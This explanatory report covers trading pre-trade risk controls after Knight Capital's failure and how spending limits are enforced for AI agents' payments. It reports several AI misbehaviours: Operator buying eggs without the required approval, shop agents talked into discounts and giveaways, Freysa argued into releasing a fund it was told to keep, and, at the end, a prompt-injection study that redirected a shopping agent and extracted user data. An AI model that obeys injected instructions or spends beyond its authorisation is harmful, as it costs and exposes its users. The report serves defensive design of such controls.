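Knight lost about $10 million a minute while its router ran, so ten minutes of investigation would have cost about $100 million. If an unnecessary stop cost $1 million, staff should have disconnected the router as soon as they thought there was a 1% chance of a malfunction on that scale. If an unnecessary stop would leave large positions unhedged and cost $20 million, the threshold rises to about 17%. Staff would struggle to work this out during an emergency, but a firm can estimate the costs beforehand and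 set a rule.

### Authority to stop and to restart

An emergency stop is of little use if the people who see the problem do not know whether they are allowed to use it. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router and tried to repair it while it was still trading. Citigroup's technology team knew how to stop its router in May 2021 but asked for another desk's approval first.

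Someone who stops trading without clear authority takes a personal risk. If the alarm is false, everyone can see what the stop cost and who caused it, whereas if the alarm is real and that person waits, the blame falls mainly on whoever caused the fault. The firm can correct this by naming in writing the people who may stop a system and the signs that justify a stop, such as a position above a certain size. Those people should be allowed to act before the cause is known, because finding it can take too long.

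EU rules require firms to have a written policy for using the kill switch, to train staff, and to plan how they will manage open orders and positions after a shutdown. Firms must test these plans every year. Compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever controls the switch, and firms must periodically test how staff would contact one another in an emergency.

Many people should be able to stop a system, because a delay can be expensive, but only a few should be able to restart it, and only after they understand what went wrong. At Citigroup, the desk that monitored algorithmic orders could also release suspended ones. On 2 May 2022, the suspended orders were worth $163 billion, more than 100 times what the algorithm sold that morning. If the desk had treated the suspensions as false alarms and released the orders, the algorithm would have resumed selling them.

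## How well the controls have worked since 2011

The credit and capital thresholds that became compulsory on 30 November 2011 made trading in US shares slightly slower and slightly cheaper, according to the most careful statistical study of the market access rule. The study measured trading costs but did not count erroneous orders, so it cannot show whether the thresholds prevent accidents. Evidence on accidents comes mainly from penalties against brokers whose checks failed and from examiners' reports.

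### A slower market with lower trading costs

Market makers lose money when prices change before they can update their quotes. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $20.02, and news arrives that makes them worth $20.05. If a faster trader buys before the market maker withdraws the offer, the market maker loses three cents a share. Economists call this adverse selection. Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone a little more to trade, so slowing down the fastest traders can make trading cheaper for the rest.

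Some of the fastest traders had used unfiltered access, and the thresholds slowed them down by requiring brokers to check their orders first. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined how this delay affected the market.

They followed 120 US stocks, 40 each from large, medium and small companies, from October 2011 to January 2012. They compared the two months before the deadline with the two months after it, using regressions of roughly this form:

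outcome = the stock's usual level + time trend + β × (1 after 30 November, 0 before) + controls + error

The main cost regressions control for the share price, its volatility, and the fraction of the company's shares traded that day. β is the change that came with the thresholds. The table gives the main estimates, from the study's *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*.

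| Measure | Average | Change after 30 November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact, 1 second after a trade | 0.028% | −0.004 percentage points |
| Price impact, 15 seconds after a trade | 0.044% | −0.007 percentage points |
| Effective spread | 0.067% | −0.004 percentage points |
| Realised spread, 1 second after a trade | 0.039% | No significant change |

Price impact, which measures adverse selection by how far the market moves in the direction of a trade just after it, fell by about 15%. The effective spread, which is what a trader pays compared with the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, fell by about 6%, or roughly 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. The realised spread, which is what the market maker keeps after the price has moved, did not change, so Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that market makers had passed the whole saving on to the people trading with them.

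Trading data do not record how long a broker's check takes, so the researchers inferred the delay from how quickly traders reacted to a new best quote. A smaller share of trades came 100 to 200 microseconds after the quote (down 2.1 percentage points), and a larger share came after more than 900 microseconds (up 2.5 points). Market makers, however, reacted a little faster. The share of their quote changes that came within five milliseconds of a trade on another exchange rose by about 1.4 points. Quotes fell in number by about a quarter and trades by about 15%, and the researchers believe some speed-dependent strategies left the market.

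In a before-and-after comparison, the apparent effect of a rule may come from some other change. Share prices became less volatile in those months, which by itself makes trading cheaper, so the researchers controlled for volatility in two ways. They also repeated the analysis around 30 November 2012, when no rule changed, and found no significant effect, so the result does not seem to come from the time of year.

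They also matched 80 of the medium and small US stocks with Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. Trades per stock fell by about 1,060 a day in the US group and rose slightly in the Canadian one. A rough estimate of spreads, based on each day's highest and lowest prices, fell by 0.26 percentage points in the United States and by 0.09 in Canada. Something other than the rule may therefore explain about a third of the US decline in estimated spreads. The comparison leaves out large companies because few Canadian firms are big enough to match.

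The direction of the effect looks more certain than its size. Effective spreads fell by 9.6%, according to an earlier paper on the same deadline quoted in Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013).

Price impact did not fall around 14 July 2011, when the checks on single orders became compulsory. Perhaps most brokers already ran those simpler checks, or perhaps only the thresholds, which need a running total, delayed orders enough to affect price impact. Either way, the benefit came from delay, so a rule that delayed orders equally without checking them would presumably have made trading cheaper too. The study is good evidence that the thresholds did not harm the market, but little evidence of whether they would stop a faulty router.

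### How Goldman Sachs unblocked its own faulty orders

On 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's failure, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges in less than an hour. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a fixed price. Goldman's system held a list of options trades that the firm was willing to make if a suitable customer order arrived, and these were meant to stay inside the firm until then. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error, made when Goldman introduced new trading software, turned them into live orders, each priced at $1.

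Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began canceling the ones it had already sent, but it did not finish in time. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening.

Two of Goldman's automatic checks could have prevented this. One compared an order's price with the market, but it allowed much larger differences before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC found that the regular limits would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The other, a circuit breaker, blocked outgoing messages when they exceeded a certain rate. It triggered, but Goldman's staff repeatedly switched the flow of orders back on before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' summary of the SEC's order, *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

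Goldman had a policy on lifting these blocks but had not distributed it properly, and the employees responsible did not fully understand it. A hard block that the staff on duty can lift whenever it gets in the way protects the firm little better than a warning.

Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million, more than Knight lost, but it lost only about $38 million because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Two options exchanges owned by the NYSE's parent company cancelled roughly 80% of the mistaken contracts traded on them, according to an unnamed source in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013). Goldman's prices were so far off that its trades clearly qualified as errors under the cancellation rules. Those rules had done little for Knight, which had got its quantities wrong rather than its prices.

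The SEC also found a fault in Goldman's capital threshold, unrelated to the options orders. Goldman calculated its use of the threshold only every 30 minutes, and no software stopped its orders if it exceeded the limit. A firm accumulating positions at Knight's average pace would add about $4.4 billion between two calculations. For several months, the calculation also left out some business units. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

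### Limits too high to stop anything at Merrill Lynch

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage owned by Bank of America, set its limits so high that hardly any order could reach them. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares, or about three months' trading. Some of its trading strategies had a limit of 25 million shares. These figures come from the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), which reports that Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

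In a mini-flash crash, a share price collapses and recovers within seconds. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* describes how Merrill caused such swings. In September 2012, a customer asked it to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day. A trader mistakenly sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the share price fell more than 99%, also in less than two seconds.

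Three weeks later, another erroneous Merrill order sent shares of the oil company Anadarko down 99%. The drop briefly cut the company's market value by $45 billion (Germaine, 2016, *Merrill Lynch Pays $15.5M In 'Mini-Flash' Crash Fines*).

After the SEC began to investigate, Merrill cut its 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares. A limit of 50,000 shares would have stopped both the Tyco order and the Qualys order as they were entered. Merrill's business could evidently have tolerated lower limits earlier, since it was able to divide some of them by 500.

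The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million, a record for the market access rule at the time. Fines from exchanges brought the total to $15.5 million, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016). The SEC also found that Merrill had failed to assess its controls properly despite several warning signs, and had violated the requirement for a chief executive's certificate in 2013 and 2014.

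The faulty orders at Knight, Goldman and Merrill came from the brokers' own software and staff. When the SEC wrote the rule, its main worry was customers' unfiltered access, which Mary Schapiro of the SEC had compared to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license."

### What the fines add up to

The SEC's announcement of the Merrill case also lists penalties against three other firms under the rule: $5 million for Latour Trading, $4 million for Morgan Stanley and $2.44 million for Wedbush. These and the penalties against Knight ($12 million), Goldman ($7 million) and Merrill ($12.5 million) total about $43 million.

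*10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* (Bashur and Eckert, 2021) reports that fines totaled about $80 million over the rule's first ten years. That averages about $5,800 a year for each of the roughly 1,375 brokers the rule covers. Fines at that rate would give a broker little financial reason to install checks that the SEC expected to cost $96,000 a year.

That comparison understates the deterrent, because a broker without checks is far more likely to be fined than the average firm, and a fine also brings legal costs and bad publicity. Still, the possible trading loss is probably the stronger motive. Goldman lost more than five times its fine even after the cancellations, and would have lost about 70 times the fine without them.

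The cases are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail, because investigators had reason to reconstruct events in detail only where something had gone wrong. The errors at Knight, Goldman and Merrill also date from 2012 to 2014, when many of the checks were new, although the SEC announced the last of the penalties in 2016.

### What examiners still find

Examiners also inspect firms that have not had an accident. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) lists weaknesses it has found in brokers' market access controls, and many resemble the failures of a decade earlier.

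Some brokers set limits that make no sense for their business, as Merrill did, or cannot produce a record of why they chose them. Some have no adequate procedure for changing a limit during the day. Their staff raise limits without approval or without recording the reason, and the firm does not make sure temporary increases end on time.

FINRA found that some brokers leave certain types of order out of their price checks, including orders for the closing auction. Knight's price cap similarly did not cover orders for the opening auction. FINRA also found brokers that rely on several separate risk systems without checking the combined total, so a customer could send too many messages through different connections without exceeding the limit on any of them.

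Other brokers rely on tools from exchanges or software companies without understanding how they work. Some of them let the exchange set the thresholds, although the market access rule reserves that decision for the broker.

FINRA carries over findings from earlier reports if it continues to see them, so the list is good evidence that these weaknesses have persisted for 14 years after the rule took effect. The list does not show how common they are, because FINRA does not say how many brokers it examined or what share of them had each problem.

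The same report describes practices that FINRA considers effective. Some brokers test whether their hard blocks trigger, and use software to return a raised credit limit to its old level. They require staff who release an order stopped by a soft block to record why, and a supervisor reviews the reasons separately. Some also choose a substitute in advance for each piece of market data, so the check can use the last sale or the previous day's close if the current quote is missing. Citigroup's London desk could have used such a substitute in 2022, when a missing price disabled the warning about the size of its basket.

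One of these practices is meant to catch a series of small orders that together push the price too far, even though each is close to the latest quote. The broker records the market price when it sends the first child order of a large parent order, and compares later prices with it.

### Why the lack of a second Knight proves little

None of the brokers in these later cases is known to have lost as much as Knight. Goldman's loss of $38 million and Citigroup's 2022 loss of $48 million were each about a tenth of Knight's trading loss or less. Losses as large as Knight's are so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that the rule works.

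Suppose that such losses strike at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none) = e^(−λt)

If losses like Knight's would happen once every ten years on average without effective checks, the chance of none in the 14 years after Knight would be e^(−1.4), or about 25%, so their absence would not be surprising even if the checks had achieved nothing. If the rate were one every five years, the chance would be about 6%, and the absence of such losses would be better evidence that something had improved. But nobody knows what the rate would have been. Trading at this speed was fairly new in 2012, and the rule was already in force when Knight's failure happened.

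Goldman's error was dangerous, with a potential loss larger than Knight's, but a count of actual losses leaves it out because the exchanges cancelled trades afterwards. Counting only losses therefore gives the pre-trade checks credit for what the exchanges did.

A fall in losses could not be attributed to the market access rule alone, because other protections changed in the same years. Exchanges changed their rules on cancelling trades, and in 2013 they began to phase in price bands, known as limit up-limit down, which prevent a share from trading too far from its recent average price. Either change could make an error cheaper even if the broker had no checks of its own. Brokers had also watched Knight nearly fail, and some surely improved how they install and test software as a result.

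Successes are also much harder to see than failures. When a check rejects a mistaken order, the trader corrects it and the broker has no reason to tell anyone. In the clearest documented success, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders in 2022. The public knows about it only because other parts of the same basket got through and led to an investigation.

Even a complete count of rejected orders would not be enough, because some of them were orders that the customer wanted. A fair estimate would need three numbers:

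loss prevented = rejected orders × share that were mistakes × average loss each mistake would have caused

Suppose a broker's pre-trade checks reject 10,000 orders a year, and 2% of those are mistakes that would have cost $5,000 each on average. The checks save the broker $1 million a year. If one of the mistakes would have caused a loss like Knight's, they save more than $400 million, so the result depends almost entirely on a few rare events. The number of rejections should be in the broker's logs, but finding the share that were mistakes requires someone to review a sample. The average loss avoided has to come from a model, since nobody can observe what a blocked order would have done.

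### The cost of the checks and the objections to them

If all 1,375 brokers spent the SEC's estimate of $96,000 a year on checks, they would spend about $132 million a year in total. If every investor saved the 0.004% that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured, the savings would cover that cost after about $3.3 trillion of share trading, a small fraction of a year's trading in the United States. At $1 million per broker, which is closer to what some commenters expected, covering the cost would take about $34 trillion of trading.

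This calculation overstates the rule's benefit. Ordinary traders paid less because market makers lost less to fast traders, so much of the saving was a transfer from fast traders to ordinary ones. But the checks were meant to prevent accidents, and the calculation leaves out any that they did prevent.

Some opponents thought the SEC had gone too far. Smith (2010), in *Sponsored Access Regulation and Market Fairness*, warned that the agency's proposed ban on unfiltered access might be too broad. According to the liquidity study, trading became cheaper for most people after the ban. This answers part of the objection, though not for the firms whose strategies no longer worked.

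On the day the thresholds became compulsory, Adam Afshar, who ran the computerised trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, told a conference in New York that under the rule brokers would "trade fast and customers trade slower." He warned that this could cause significant damage (Flanagan, 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*).

The rule delays brokers' own orders too, because they must also be checked against a capital threshold. But a broker can build that check into its own trading program, while a customer's order has to pass through someone else's system, so the broker may well keep a speed advantage.

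Research on other changes in speed supports the view that slower trading can be better for the market. Some firms send price information between Chicago and New York by microwave, which heavy rain disrupts. *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (Sokolov, 2017) found that adverse selection fell and liquidity improved when bad weather took away the fastest traders' advantage. Sokolov also co-wrote the 2021 study.

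His result doesn't settle Afshar's complaint, though, and in one respect it supports him. Rain narrowed the gap between fast and slow traders, whereas Afshar feared that the rule would open a new gap between brokers and their customers. The 2021 study found that trading became cheaper across the market as a whole. It did not test whether brokers took business from the customers they had slowed down, so we still don't know whether the arrangement is fair.

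Critics have also complained from the start that the rule is unclear. On the first compliance date in July 2011, a post on the trade website A-Team Insight, *Not Much Ado About …*, said most firms had probably found a way to comply, "whatever compliance means". Ten years later, Bashur and Eckert called the rule a textbook example of regulation by enforcement. They argued that brokers had to work out its requirements from fines and scattered informal guidance, much of it from exchanges and FINRA.

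The SEC deliberately made its standard flexible, and in the worst cases the vagueness hardly mattered. Any broker could see without a more precise rule that a limit of 5 million shares was useless for a stock that traded 79,000 a day. But the Merrill case gives little help to a broker choosing between limits of 10,000 and 30,000 shares for that stock. FINRA's yearly lists are more useful for such decisions, though they create no new requirements and following them doesn't guarantee that a broker will avoid a penalty.

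The best-supported objection is that a firm can comply on paper while its controls do nothing. Knight had reviewed its controls, and its chief executive had signed a certificate. Merrill had limits, and Goldman had circuit breakers and a policy on when to lift them. FINRA still finds brokers whose annual reviews don't list the systems and limits they reviewed.

Enforcement only partly solves the problem of ineffective limits. The SEC treats them as violations, and Merrill lowered its limits once the SEC was investigating, but by then it had disrupted the market many times. A broker can find ineffective limits sooner by testing them. It can enter an oversized order in a test system to see whether the order is blocked, or run a year of past orders through each limit and count the rejections. A limit of 25 million shares per order would very likely have rejected none of them.

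## How AI agents are given money and how their spending is capped

Whoever gives an AI agent a way to pay can also limit its spending. As of late 2026, card networks, payment companies and crypto firms offer payment methods designed for agents. Most include some form of spending limit, which is a ceiling on the amount an agent can pay or commit, enforced by software outside the agent. The limits differ in what they count, who sets them and where the enforcement software runs.

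### Cards, mandates, wallets and bills

Payment companies replace the owner's card number with a token, a code that stands for the card and works only under certain conditions. They do this because an agent with the card number could spend up to the card's credit limit, and anyone who tricked the agent into revealing the number could use it elsewhere. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that works for a single seller, up to a maximum amount, until it expires or the agent revokes it.

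Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives examples in which a customer asks an agent for running shoes for no more than $150, or a flight for no more than $350. The customer verifies her identity, and the agent sends Visa a purchase instruction that must include an expiry time and a "decline threshold", the amount above which a payment should fail. The agent can retrieve a token for her card only after it has shown her some options and she has picked one. Visa also requires agents to register so that it can check their digital signatures when they ask for tokens.

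A signed mandate is a digital record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such mandates. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards, is now developing it further. Mastercard maintains a similar draft standard called Verifiable Intent.

Crypto wallets let an agent pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Many use x402, a protocol in which a website answers a program's request with a price and the program pays before it gets the data. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers developers a preview of a similar service with wallets from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* lists long unsupervised sessions and the models' unpredictability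 among the risks.

A prepaid balance caps an agent's total spending at the amount its owner has deposited, though an automatic top-up would remove that cap. The start-up Skyfire sells prepaid accounts with preset spending limits, according to VentureBeat.

With metered services, the agent first uses computing power, data or another AI model, and the supplier records the usage and bills for it later. Mastercard has a scheme for such purchases, which it illustrates with a coffee shop whose agent builds a website. The shop approves a plan and a spending limit, which a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) records. The agent then pays for images, text and hosting with digital vouchers, which the suppliers add up and redeem later.

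### One purchase under AP2, step by step

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example in which an agent is allowed to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it spends $199.

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts the conditions: the shop, the maximum and the expiry time.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it, shows the user these conditions. If she approves, she gets a signed "open" mandate, which names no particular purchase yet. It includes the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use it.
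3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and the price. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for exactly $199. In the example it does so 13 seconds after the open mandate was created.
4. The agent sends both payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's card details. This company, and the card network if one is involved, checks the signatures, the shop and the amount. It releases the means of payment only if everything matches.
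5. The shop receives a separate pair of mandates covering the goods. It checks that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket.

A party that refuses must send back a receipt with an error code. If the credential provider refuses, the agent gets no means of payment, and if the shop refuses, it does not complete the sale.

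Companies, rather than the agent itself, perform these checks before any money moves. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires every check to run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI to handle the transaction.

The separation is weaker in two places. First, one company may play several or all of the roles, so the firm that runs the agent may also check its payments. Second, to prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several baskets, AP2 forbids it to present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though the agent is the only party the protocol treats as untrusted. It would be safer for the credential provider to record which mandates the agent has already used.

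### Caps on each purchase and caps on the total

A cap on each purchase has the same weakness as a maximum order size: it does not limit the total.

AP2 has a condition for each kind of cap. The "amount range" applies to a single payment. The "budget" applies to all payments under a mandate that the agent may use repeatedly:

new payment + all earlier approved payments ≤ budget

Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the agent has already spent $850. A $199 purchase is within a $200 cap on each payment, but it would bring the total to $1,049, so the credential provider must refuse it. A payment counts toward the total as soon as it is approved, before the money arrives, much as a broker's exposure check counts orders before they execute.

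The budget is optional, and enforcing it requires someone to track the agent's total spending. If the mandate lets the agent choose between two cards from different companies, each company sees only the payments on its own card, so neither can enforce the budget unless it also knows the other's total.

The documentation could also lead developers to confuse dollars and cents. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so a $200 cap is written as 20000. It specifies a currency for the budget but not a unit, and the example, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. A developer who assumed cents would write a $1,000 budget as 100000, and software that read this as dollars would allow $100,000. Citigroup's trader made a similar error in 2022 by typing a dollar amount into a field for index units.

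Stripe tracks how much a seller has charged to each token. The token's record, described in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, includes the amount collected so far and the maximum, and the billing company Orb explains that a seller can charge a recurring token several times within that maximum. The agent creates the tokens and, following Stripe's instructions, sets each maximum to match the price of the purchase. This stops the seller from charging more than agreed, but it doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to too many purchases, because each new purchase gets a new token.

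Stripe also caps spending when agents sign up for online services such as those of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The default limit is $100 a month at any one provider, according to Cloudflare, as quoted on sysdesign-wiki, a reference site for programmers. The owner can raise the limit but the agent cannot. There is no overall limit across providers, so an agent that signs up with 30 of them could spend $3,000 a month.

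Visa's decline threshold has a similar gap. It applies to a single purchase instruction, and the instruction has no field for a total across all of a customer's instructions. The number of instructions stays low because the customer takes part in choosing each purchase.

A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, lists budgets and limits on repeat payments among the conditions a user can sign under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

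Wallets for agents more often have a cumulative cap. In Coinbase's agent wallet, the user sets one maximum for each call to a paid service and another for each session. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lets owners set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly limits. A session limit is the weakest of these cumulative caps because it bounds total spending only if the number of sessions is also limited. An agent with a $50 session limit that starts 20 sessions in a day can spend $1,000.

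| Scheme | Who sets the limit | Cap on each purchase | Cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | User approves conditions the agent drafts | Optional | Optional, for repeated use of one mandate |
| Stripe token | Agent | Yes | Only across charges on the same token |
| Visa | Customer | Yes, for each purchase instruction | None across instructions |
| Coinbase agent wallet | User | Yes | For each session |
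| Circle agent wallet | Owner | Yes | Daily, weekly and monthly |
| Prepaid balance | Whoever funds it | Depends on the provider | The balance |

Payments that an agent has scheduled but not yet made raise the same problem as open orders. The payment company Dakota counts them toward the limit for the period in which they fall due, because they reduce what the agent has left to spend. Dakota sets a limit for each payee and another for the agent as a whole, and warns developers that software which checks only the payee limit could schedule payments that exceed the agent's overall limit.

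### Where the limit runs and who can change it

A limit can run in the agent's own software, at the company that holds the money, or on a blockchain. Coinbase offers all three.

The first is a set of spending controls for programs that pay through x402. They include a maximum for each payment, a cap on the rolling total and a list of approved payees. Coinbase makes all of them optional, so a developer who sets none has no limit. A maximum set for one currency leaves payments in every other currency uncapped. The controls are "client-side", meaning they run in the program that makes the payments. They work well against an agent that can only ask that program to pay, but an agent that writes and runs its own code might be able to change the program or pay without it.

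The limits in Coinbase's agent wallet are harder to get around. The user sets them in the wallet's interface, and the agent cannot change them or add funds. The agent can pay for x402 services but cannot send money to an address of its choice. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, the company keeps the cryptographic keys that authorise payments in its own systems and never exposes them to the language model.

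Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes the third method. The user signs a permission that specifies a spender, a token, an amount and a period. A smart contract handles the spending and enforces the limit regardless of what the agent's software does. The allowance resets each period, like a daily trading limit.

If a program stores its running total of spending only in its own memory, restarting the program resets the total to zero, and two copies running at once can each spend the full allowance. Base, the blockchain network that Coinbase started, therefore tells developers to cap total spending "durably across processes". It also advises them to keep the wallet's rules independent of any instructions a seller's website returns, since a dishonest seller could try to persuade the agent to pay more.

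Changing a spending limit can also reset the count of what an agent has spent. Dakota used to make customers cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit, and the new one started with nothing spent. If an agent had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raised the limit to $20,000, the agent could then spend the full $20,000. Dakota now carries over the earlier spending, so the agent could spend only $11,000 more.

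Providers also differ in how they confirm that a person wants to change an agent's limits. Circle e-mails the owner a code, which is a reasonable safeguard unless the agent can read the owner's e-mail, as assistants are often allowed to do. Fireblocks, which sells crypto wallets to businesses, puts these changes under "dual control", so one person cannot make them alone.

Circle's limits don't work on its test network, so developers have to use real money to test whether a limit blocks an oversized payment. A low limit and a small payment would keep the test cheap.

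### When a person approves the purchase

Most schemes let a person approve either the final purchase or a set of conditions beforehand. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) shows the difference with two requests. For "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", the user confirms the exact goods and price, and the approval lasts about 15 minutes. For "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse", the user signs the conditions, which stay valid for 1 to 30 days, and the agent decides the rest.

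Software can check only the amount and the shop in the second request, because Mastercard's draft includes the brand, colour and size just for information. An agent that spends $290 on a child's racket the user can't use has still stayed within its limit.

AP2 is designed to catch misunderstandings before the user leaves. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the agent must repeat back its understanding of what to buy, and the user must confirm it, for example with a fingerprint. A shop that is unsure whether its goods fit the request can also ask the user to come back and confirm or add details.

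Users have the most information when they approve the final purchase, but this approval helps only if the agent has to ask for it. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, on a card he had stored with the grocery service. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, and it acknowledged that the safeguard had failed. The safeguard depended on the model recognising that it was about to buy something and stopping. Under Visa's scheme or AP2's, the agent would have had no way to pay until the user approved.

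Frequent approval requests create the same problem that Citigroup's traders had with their warnings. Someone who approves 50 small purchases a day will probably stop reading the requests. With a cumulative cap, the owner approves a budget once and reviews only the purchases that would push spending over it, but she doesn't see each mistake as it happens.

### The rules for trading and the rules for buying

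The market access rule covers orders however they were generated, so it already applies when an AI agent's order to buy shares reaches a US exchange or alternative trading system through a broker. The broker must check the order like any other, whether the agent belongs to a hedge fund or an individual investor.

FINRA says its rules are technology-neutral and apply to AI as they do to other tools. The section on AI agents in its 2026 oversight report warns that agents may act without a person's approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can make a decision hard to trace. The report suggests that brokers consider where a person should stay involved, track what agents do, and restrict what they can do. These suggestions do not include a spending limit.

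An agent can also trade without a broker. Coinbase advertises that its agent wallets can trade any token on the Base network. These trades generally take place between crypto wallets, outside the exchanges and brokers that Rule 15c3-5 covers, so the only checks are those of the wallet and the trading venue.

For ordinary purchases, no US rule appears to require a bank, card network or shop to keep a running total of an agent's spending and refuse payments above a ceiling. Card companies check payments against the customer's credit limit or balance, but a credit limit reflects what the customer can repay, and someone with a $15,000 limit may want her agent to spend no more than $100.

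US consumer law mostly protects customers after a payment has been made. It caps a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, and Regulation E limits losses from unauthorised transfers out of bank accounts. Both depend on whether the payment was authorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the other person the card or password, at least until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Regulators wrote this rule with friends and relatives in mind, and how it applies to software is unsettled. If an owner gives an agent her card details and it buys the wrong thing, the law may well treat the purchase as authorised.

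The European Union comes closer to requiring a check beforehand. Its payment rules generally require customers to authenticate an online payment in a way that is tied to the exact amount and payee. Payment companies may skip this for payments of up to €30, but only until the skipped payments add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. This is a small cumulative check, written to limit fraud. But when a shop collects payments under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, the customer usually authenticates only at the start. Regulators will have to decide whether a purchase by an agent under a signed mandate resembles that or needs a fresh approval. Mastercard's draft does not claim that its mandates comply with the European rules.

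A business that uses an agent has even fewer protections, since much of this law covers only consumers. The limits on its agent's spending come mainly from contracts and the software it chooses.

### What agents have done with real money

In March and April 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The business started with about $1,000 and ended up worth less than $800. The sharpest drop came after the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts, and turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

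The starting balance limited how much the agent could lose, and the agent did not come close to using it up. The problem was individual decisions, each of which the agent could afford. A cap on each purchase would have done little about discounts, which lose money without any payment leaving the account, so a shop's agent also needs a limit on what it can give away.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools made the shop mostly profitable. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager, partly to limit the first one's generosity. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the manager was too similar to the first agent to be a good check on it, since both ran on the same underlying model.

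The Wall Street Journal put a version of the shop in its newsroom late in 2025, again with $1,000 to start. Reporters persuaded the agent to give goods away and to order a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red. The starting balance evidently was not a hard limit, since the account fell below zero. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the trial is a better guide to what a determined customer might do than to ordinary use. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all these trials.

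An agent's balance limits its spending more reliably than an instruction does. In November 2024 the creators of an agent called Freysa put it in charge of a prize fund, told it never to release the money, and invited people to pay to send it messages arguing for a release. The first 481 attempts failed, but the 482nd succeeded, and the agent transferred the whole fund, about $47,000. Its software allowed it to send everything. A $500 cap on each transfer would have limited the loss from that decision to $500.

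An accident can have the same result. In February 2026 a crypto-trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on social media a few hundred dollars' worth of a token and sent its entire holding of that token instead. Press reports put the value at $250,000 or more, though the recipient could sell the tokens for only a fraction of that. The agent's developer blamed a restart that had wiped its memory of what it owned. Nothing in the wallet stopped a single transfer hundreds of times larger than intended, and no one could reverse it because blockchain payments are final.

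Even without an AI agent, software has run up metered bills in much the same way that Knight's router ran up trading losses. In 2020 Sudeep Chauhan, the founder of a small software company, described how a test program that read web pages kept following links and starting new copies of itself. The company had set a $7 budget with Google's cloud service, but the budget only sent alerts, which arrived after most of the cost had been incurred, and the service kept running. The bill reached about $72,000 within hours, though Google later waived it.

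When an owner raises Stripe's $100 limit at Cloudflare, Cloudflare suggests setting budget alerts, which are a form of post-trade monitoring.

These cases are weak evidence of how often agents misspend money, because people publish the striking ones and several were games or tests. They are more useful for comparing the limits. A balance or a wallet's own cap limited the loss where it worked as a hard stop, but instructions to the model, a second model's approval and alerts did not reliably prevent losses.

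### Security tests of agent payments

An agent reads product pages, reviews and messages from sellers, and a dishonest seller can hide instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. In a study from early 2026, Debi and Zhu tested this attack on a shopping agent built with AP2 and one of Google's Gemini models. They changed which products the agent recommended and got it to reveal a user's private data.

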